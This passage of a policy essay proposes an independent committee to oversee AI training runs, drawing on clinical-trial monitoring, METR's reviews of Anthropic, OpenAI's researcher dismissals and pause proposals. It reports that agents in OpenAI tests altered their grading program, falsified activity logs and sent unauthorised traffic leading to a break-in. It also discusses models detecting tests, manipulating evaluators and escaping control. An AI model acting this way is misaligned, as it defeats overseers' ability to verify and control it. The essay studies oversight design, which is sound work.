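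Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but it allowed sharp criticism and made no redactions. During the company's checks, METR made minor changes in response to comments but did not change its conclusions. However, the review was fairly light and relied solely on the internal Risk Report, without the access that the six METR employees have since received. Readers also can't know whether the possibility of a veto led the reviewers to soften their wording. None of the 12 developers in the December 2025 study promised to let outsiders write their findings without interference.

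Two other METR reviews followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The report had relied on a survey of how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative.

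In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the company's models as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found a weakness in how the company had supported it or applied its own threshold. A company that wants to continue might well write reports with these weaknesses, because it starts from the answer and stops once the argument looks sufficient, but an honest company might also write them because the science is immature. The AI researcher Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies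 rarely make structured claims that anyone could verify. Without standards like those auditors use to check a company's accounts, METR often has to judge whether the company asked the right question.

The November work also showed how company control over publication can limit the evidence readers see. METR saw far more of the company's private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, since helping every developer move faster could itself be dangerous. But a company would also want to withhold this information for commercial reasons, and an outsider can't tell the two motives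 apart.

METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether that material mattered. Such a statement at least keeps readers from assuming that the limited public evidence is all the evidence. Redactions need not be this extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted except where noted. The November project may have been redacted more heavily because it dealt with evidence about how fast a company does AI research, which is closely tied to the company's most valuable secrets.

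A clinical trial's monitoring committee also keeps most of its evidence secret, but a regulator can ask for the records afterwards. Readers of METR's November assessment have to trust METR's judgement of material they may never see.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees as well as companies, because an employee often knows which log to open or which result looked strange. In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how safely employees can help them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees denying misconduct.

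ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly explain what the researchers had disclosed.

Korbak reported being told that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job and that OpenAI gave no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired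 the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Their letter said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and it urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside the company.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has good reasons to protect some information, such as an unrepaired security flaw, and a leak can do real damage, as Orexigen's did to its own trial. But OpenAI also has an interest in controlling what an investigator of its worst incident hears. The researchers have their reputations to defend. Both accounts could be partly true if the three broke a written rule while doing what they thought their jobs required.

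The effect on colleagues depends only partly on who is right. An employee who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will be tempted to say as little as possible, and may hesitate to report an alarming result. OpenAI could make employees less afraid by explaining what kind of disclosure broke which rule, without repeating the confidential information. The December 2025 study had already noted that OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Anthropic's framework promised that protection and allowed anonymous reports.

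### The companies' case for deciding themselves

Developers can reply that nobody else knows enough to make these decisions. Anthropic's staff noticed the odd notes to a reviewer during Claude Mythos Preview's training and could trace them to particular tasks. An outsider visiting for a week would probably have missed them. Anthropic itself describes its programme for evaluators as an attempt to close the gap between outsiders' understanding of its systems and its own. Insiders can also act within minutes, which no outside body can easily do.

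Events in 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI declared its model Critical and delayed its release, and Anthropic withheld a model that many customers would have paid for. Both companies paused some training while reportedly preparing to sell shares. If they had considered only money, they would have made at least some of those decisions differently. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, welcomed the changes of pace as a good first step but wanted slowdowns that outsiders can predict and verify instead of ad hoc decisions.

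Insiders' knowledge is a better reason for them to gather and explain the evidence than for them to make the final judgment on it. They also know less than they may think. Hugging Face had already disclosed a break-in when OpenAI established that its own models were responsible.

Developers can also point out that a single company might well lose more from a disaster than any other victim, and that its employees have families who would live through it too. But in the example, a developer that loses 500 units may be the largest individual loser while everyone else together loses 4,500. The developer would have to bear half of the total loss to bring its threshold for investigating down to 1.4%, and no company could bear that share of a disaster that killed thousands of people.

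Merck knew more about rofecoxib than anyone else and had a great deal to lose if the drug harmed patients, but adding a warning to the label still took almost two years.

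## Could an independent committee watch AI training?

No AI developer has announced an outside committee that reviews a training run's results at planned points and recommends whether to continue. METR's team inside Anthropic comes closest, but it writes risk assessments and cannot pause a run. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) found that no frontier developer had described who outside the company could stop anything. The draft charter below borrows rules from clinical trials where they seem to fit, and its numbers are suggestions.

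### A draft charter

| Item | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Members | Two specialists in testing AI models, a statistician, a security engineer, a biologist, a cybersecurity researcher and a representative of the public, with three of the seven always on call |
| Exclusions | Anyone with shares in an AI developer, income from one, or a partner or close relative on its staff, and anyone who worked for one in the past year |
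| Access | Original test records, transcripts and checkpoints, and the right to run further tests |
| Scheduled looks | Before and after pre-training, weekly during RL, before staff use the model, and before it gets new tools or network access |
| Emergency looks | Any employee, outside evaluator or automatic alert can call one, and the on-call members meet within two hours |
| Evidence | A weak signal starts a retest on a separate copy, one credible sign of danger justifies restrictions, and a claim of benefit needs confirmation on new tasks |
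| Default | During an emergency look, the activity that the finding concerns stays on hold |
| Secrecy | Training staff do not see the committee's tests, and the committee publishes each decision within 90 days without dangerous details |
| Power | The committee can hold any activity on an agreed list, and after 14 days the developer can appeal to an independent panel while the hold continues |
| Resuming | The committee writes its conditions within three days of a hold, and lifting the hold takes five of the seven votes |

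### Finding and paying the members

The exclusions would rule out many of the best candidates, because people often learn to test frontier models by working for a developer. Well-published machine-learning researchers could not easily replace them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from the government body CAISI and from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research.

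Several developers could share one committee, so five companies would need seven members instead of 35. A developer's experts could also brief the members and then leave, as a trial sponsor's experts do. This would make good use of scarce expertise, but the members would still need to know enough to notice what the experts left out.

Funding is easier to arrange than expertise. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Rosenbacke and colleagues want all participating developers to pay into a fund run by an independent body. Under the draft charter, that body would also appoint the committee's members for fixed terms, and developers could not dismiss them. Anthropic has proposed something similar for a future law. The Decoder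 describes a plan to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that no company could choose the most lenient one.

Members could still come to see things as the company does after months among its engineers. Fixed terms and a record of every decision not to act both limit this. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend such a record because supervisors often fail by leaving their powers unused. They cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

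### What the committee sees, and when

Committee members need the original records because a summary can leave out the result that matters. The records must also come from a system that the model cannot access. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, report that agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs during the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face incident.

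A committee with access to training records could still fail to understand what it sees. OpenAI engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the company recognised its wider significance only after an audit in July. Outsiders reading the same records in June might have recognised it several weeks sooner, or might have missed it too. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told reporters that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. The committee should therefore be able to rerun the developer's most important tests.

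Most of the scheduled looks come at stages where Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case. The schedule adds weekly looks during RL because abilities can appear suddenly at that stage. Training continues during a scheduled look, so these meetings need not delay a run.

Emergency reviews are harder to organise. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system the US government created in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still rehearses with a target of under ten minutes. A committee that promises to meet within two hours would need similar drills, including some at night.

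Developers will object to the delay. At the chip rent assumed earlier, holding a run on 100,000 chips for two days would waste about $10 million, which is tolerable a few times a year but not every week. Under the draft charter, a weak signal therefore leads only to a retest on a copy of the model. Hastings-Woodhouse likewise recommends a wide gap between the level of ability that staff must report and the level that pauses a run.

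### Advice or a power to stop

A trial committee can do its job just by giving advice, partly because a regulator can read the records later and refuse to approve the drug. No American regulator has that power over a training run. People outside the AI company would also bear most of the loss from a serious mistake, so the case for leaving the decision to the company is weaker than in medicine.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares evaluators inside AI companies with supervisors inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that Anthropic's plan leaves out what makes bank supervision effective. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor who displeases it. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and both sides know the next step in advance. Ultimately, the supervisor can freeze a product or block a dividend. Gyges is harsher and thinks presenting METR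 as a meaningful check is suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight. That goes too far, since METR has published criticism that Anthropic would surely rather have avoided, but criticism arrives after a decision and a company can ignore it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would let an independent supervisor halt a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting agents work outside a sealed system. A concern would go first to a named executive, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The draft charter reverses this order in an emergency by having the committee impose a hold, which the developer can then appeal. The committee can reasonably act first because a mistaken two-week hold is expensive but reversible.

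Such a committee would be weak because its power would come from a contract. *Coordinated Pausing* notes that in many countries it is hard to force a company to keep a promise to pause, so a developer could break the contract and pay the penalty. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could also withdraw or move the work abroad. They suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers insist on supervision, but expect that a law will be needed to bind unwilling companies. A contract would still help with the more ordinary problem of managers who accept the rules in principle but are behind schedule.

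### Secrecy with a different purpose

The committee monitoring a clinical trial keeps interim results from the sponsor. Keeping test results from an AI developer would be impractical, because the developer runs many of the tests itself, and unsafe, because it needs the results to protect its systems. A committee watching AI training should instead hide its own test tasks from the people who train the model, who might otherwise train it to pass them, perhaps unintentionally.

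The public should learn more about AI training than it does about a trial in progress, because it shares the risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing that a decision was made, who made it, whether anyone challenged it and what happened afterwards, while the supervisor keeps the evidence. Anthropic's agreement with METR is a reasonable model for handling sensitive details. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model designs.

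Leaks are a danger, though seven more people add little risk at a company where many employees already have access. The members' own computers may be a bigger problem. *Coordinated Pausing* warns that auditors' security is rarely as strong as a developer's, and suggests viewing the most sensitive material in rooms with no network connection.

### An example: unexpected skill at designing proteins

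Suppose a developer is halfway through training a general model meant mainly for programming and office work. An employee reading test transcripts notices that the model answered a data-analysis question by designing a new protein that should attach to a specific target in the body. OpenAI's results with GPT-6 make this plausible. The same skill could produce medicines or toxins, but the developer tests only for knowledge of biological weapons, not for protein design.

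The employee calls an emergency look. A model on a sealed system can't make a protein, so the main dangers are that someone steals a checkpoint or that an employee misuses one. Training on biology tasks and staff access to recent checkpoints are therefore paused, while the rest of the run continues. Two hours later, the on-call members confirm this arrangement and ask for a copy of the model to test.

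Over the next two days, testers give the copy 40 harmless design tasks, and a separate program predicts whether each protein would work. Older models succeed on about 5%, and this one succeeds on nine of the 40. A model with a true rate of 5% would do that well in about one of every 7,700 sets of 40 tasks, so luck probably doesn't explain the result, though the prediction program could still be wrong about all nine.

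Outside biologists test for possible harm by asking the model to redesign a harmless protein that resembles a toxin in the relevant ways. They judge that two of its 20 designs would probably work, but disagree about how much this matters. Some point out that specialised software can already do the same. Others reply that the software needs an expert to run it, while this model explains each step to a beginner.

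On the third day all seven members meet. They agree to keep the restrictions, because the charter requires only one credible sign of danger. Two members also want to pause the whole run, since the skill may grow every week. The other five let it continue if the developer repeats the protein tests weekly and moves recent checkpoints to its most secure storage. The five seem right, because the danger comes from people getting hold of the model. If the model had begun attacking networks during training, the other two would have had the better argument.

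The committee also writes its conditions for restoring access. The developer must list every checkpoint with the skill and show that its safeguards block dangerous requests. Outside testers try to get past the safeguards in 300 different ways, and six attempts succeed, so the restrictions stay. After repairs, the testers write 300 new attempts and none succeeds, which suggests a true success rate below about 1%. Six members then vote to give access to vetted staff and research partners. The seventh records a dissent, arguing that 1% is too high for a possible toxin. The vote does not cover a public release, where thousands of people might try to get past the safeguards and dozens could succeed.

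Meanwhile, a laboratory makes 100 of the model's proteins for medical targets. After three weeks, it finds that 12 attach as intended (confidence interval about 7% to 20%). The developer can now announce the discovery, and should report 12 in 100 rather than the nine in 40 that prompted the investigation.

The process takes about six weeks, and most of the run continues during that time. The developer pays for some tests and gets its protein tool six weeks later than it might have, which is a modest loss because nobody had planned the tool.

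### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

Drug trials and AI training runs both involve sponsors with a stake in the outcome, repeated checks of the results, and surprises. But a drug trial has a control group, so its committee can conclude that the drug caused extra deaths. An AI committee can compare a model only with older ones that differ in size, data and training all at once, so it will often not know what produced an ability or whether a rollback would remove it.

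AI training also has no single outcome on which to base a stopping boundary. Weighing a possible medicine against a possible toxin is much harder than weighing hip fractures against strokes, which the planners of the Women's Health Initiative could not do. The draft charter can specify when to investigate, but the members will have to use their judgement for much of the rest.

Unlike patients in a trial, the people a stolen model might harm never agreed to take part, and one public representative among seven members is a poor substitute for their consent. Publishing the committee's decisions at least gives others a chance to object. Only a legislature can authorise someone to accept or refuse the risk on the public's behalf.

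A model, unlike a tumour, may recognise that it is being tested, so the committee should include unannounced tests based on real work. A model might also influence the people judging it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the person who carries out pauses should have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has become able to manipulate people. This danger is speculative, but the precaution would take little effort.

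Speed is a more practical problem. An agent can do serious damage in minutes, so even a committee that meets within two hours is too slow to make the first decision on whether to stop the run. Automatic monitors and the developer's staff have to make that decision, under a rule such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit. The committee is better suited to deciding when to restart, which can usually wait a few days.

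### The stop-and-report rule for dangerous pathogens

Research on dangerous viruses also endangers people who never agreed to it, and US officials have sometimes required scientists to stop when a result surprises them. In 2016 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases added this requirement to its grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. If an engineered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, the researchers had to stop all experiments with it and send the data to the agency.

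The condition clearly stated what would trigger it, what the researchers had to do and whom they had to tell, but it relied on them to report their own results. In October 2021 the National Institutes of Health, the institute's parent agency, told Congress that mice infected with one engineered virus had unexpectedly become sicker than those infected with the original. The agency said EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, but EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018. (The agency also said the viruses in these experiments were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source.) A committee with access to the original records would not have had to wait for a report.

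A broader federal policy, published in 2024, required researchers to keep assessing their work as it progressed and to refer worrying results to a review body at their institution. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days and suspended federal funding for the most dangerous experiments in the meantime. That deadline passed without a new policy. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of such a duty than as a guide to what American laboratories must do now. Its main penalty, the loss of federal research money, would have little effect on AI developers that fund their own research.

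Testing an AI model's capabilities can itself be dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing* compares some capability evaluations to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, sometimes dangerous ones, in order to study it. Stronger elicitation may produce a more dangerous copy of the model, so the committee's charter should let it forbid tests as well as order them.

### Pausing together

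A drug company that stops a trial may also fall behind, but regulators demand the same evidence from its competitors. If an AI developer accepts a committee, the committee's rules apply only to that developer. This matters little for a two-week hold on one activity, but much more if a capability requires a six-month hold.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes solving this problem by having the other developers pause too, restrict access to similar models they have already released, and withhold related research. They could do so voluntarily under public pressure, through an agreement with one another, by all hiring the same auditor, or because a law required it. The paper describes the shared auditor as especially promising and supports an eventual legal requirement.

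Competition law is a serious obstacle to an agreement. The EU prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans unreasonable restraints of trade. Rivals who agree to stop improving their products look a lot like a cartel, and American courts may not accept the public benefit as a defence. The paper suggests that each developer commit to pausing without discussing it with the others, and that an auditor pass on warnings so competitors don't have to talk directly. It leaves the legal question to specialists. Three years later, Amodei still said that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and needed government support.

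Companies could also abuse the scheme. A leading developer might falsely report a danger to halt its rivals' training, and a trailing one might do so to catch up. If developers kept refining their methods on small models during a pause, capabilities could jump when the pause ended.

A shared committee could start more modestly, by issuing warnings. In the protein example, it could tell other developers that a general model has acquired this skill and advise them to test their own models. Each company would then act on its own results. This should raise fewer legal problems than a joint pause, and a company would gain much less from a false alarm because a warning wouldn't stop anyone's run. However, rivals would learn from the warning that the ability is achievable.

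Rosenbacke and colleagues would also start small. Binding stops would take effect only once an agreed number of developers had signed up, as many treaties do. Until then, each company would publish who can stop a run, how long each model took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. It would be a warning sign if a company started its next model before answering important questions about the last one. Publication is easy enough for one company to try alone, but a company could publish alarming figures and carry on. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the idea.

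### Waiting periods and a law

In November 2026 Amodei outlined legislation that would provide some of the authority a contract lacks. According to an investor's newsletter in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), it would let government block a training run inside a company, as well as a release, through a defined administrative process. A qualified agency would also hold back models that reached capability thresholds without matching safeguards. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but according to Parekh they proposed no government role or means of enforcement.

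Amodei also wants a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors, and adds that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the critic Häggström (2026) calculates that if AI escaped human control after six more generations of models, a 14-day wait for each would delay the disaster by only 84 days. The six generations are a guess. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do, and argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. That principle is hard to dispute, but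 one company's wait might not delay anything if a rival were only weeks behind.

The better objection to 14 days is that some tests take longer. The laboratory work in the protein example took three weeks, so a 14-day wait would have ended before the results arrived. A 60-day wait would have left time to act on them. Under the draft charter, the committee could extend the wait until the tests it requested were complete.

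Congress may not act soon. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic notes, but a pledge leaves them free to choose the terms.

*Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) describes a proposal to make outside testing for catastrophic dangers compulsory for the strongest models. The state's Senate passed it in July as part of a large economic development bill, but the House version contains nothing similar. The bill will lapse if negotiators from the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027.
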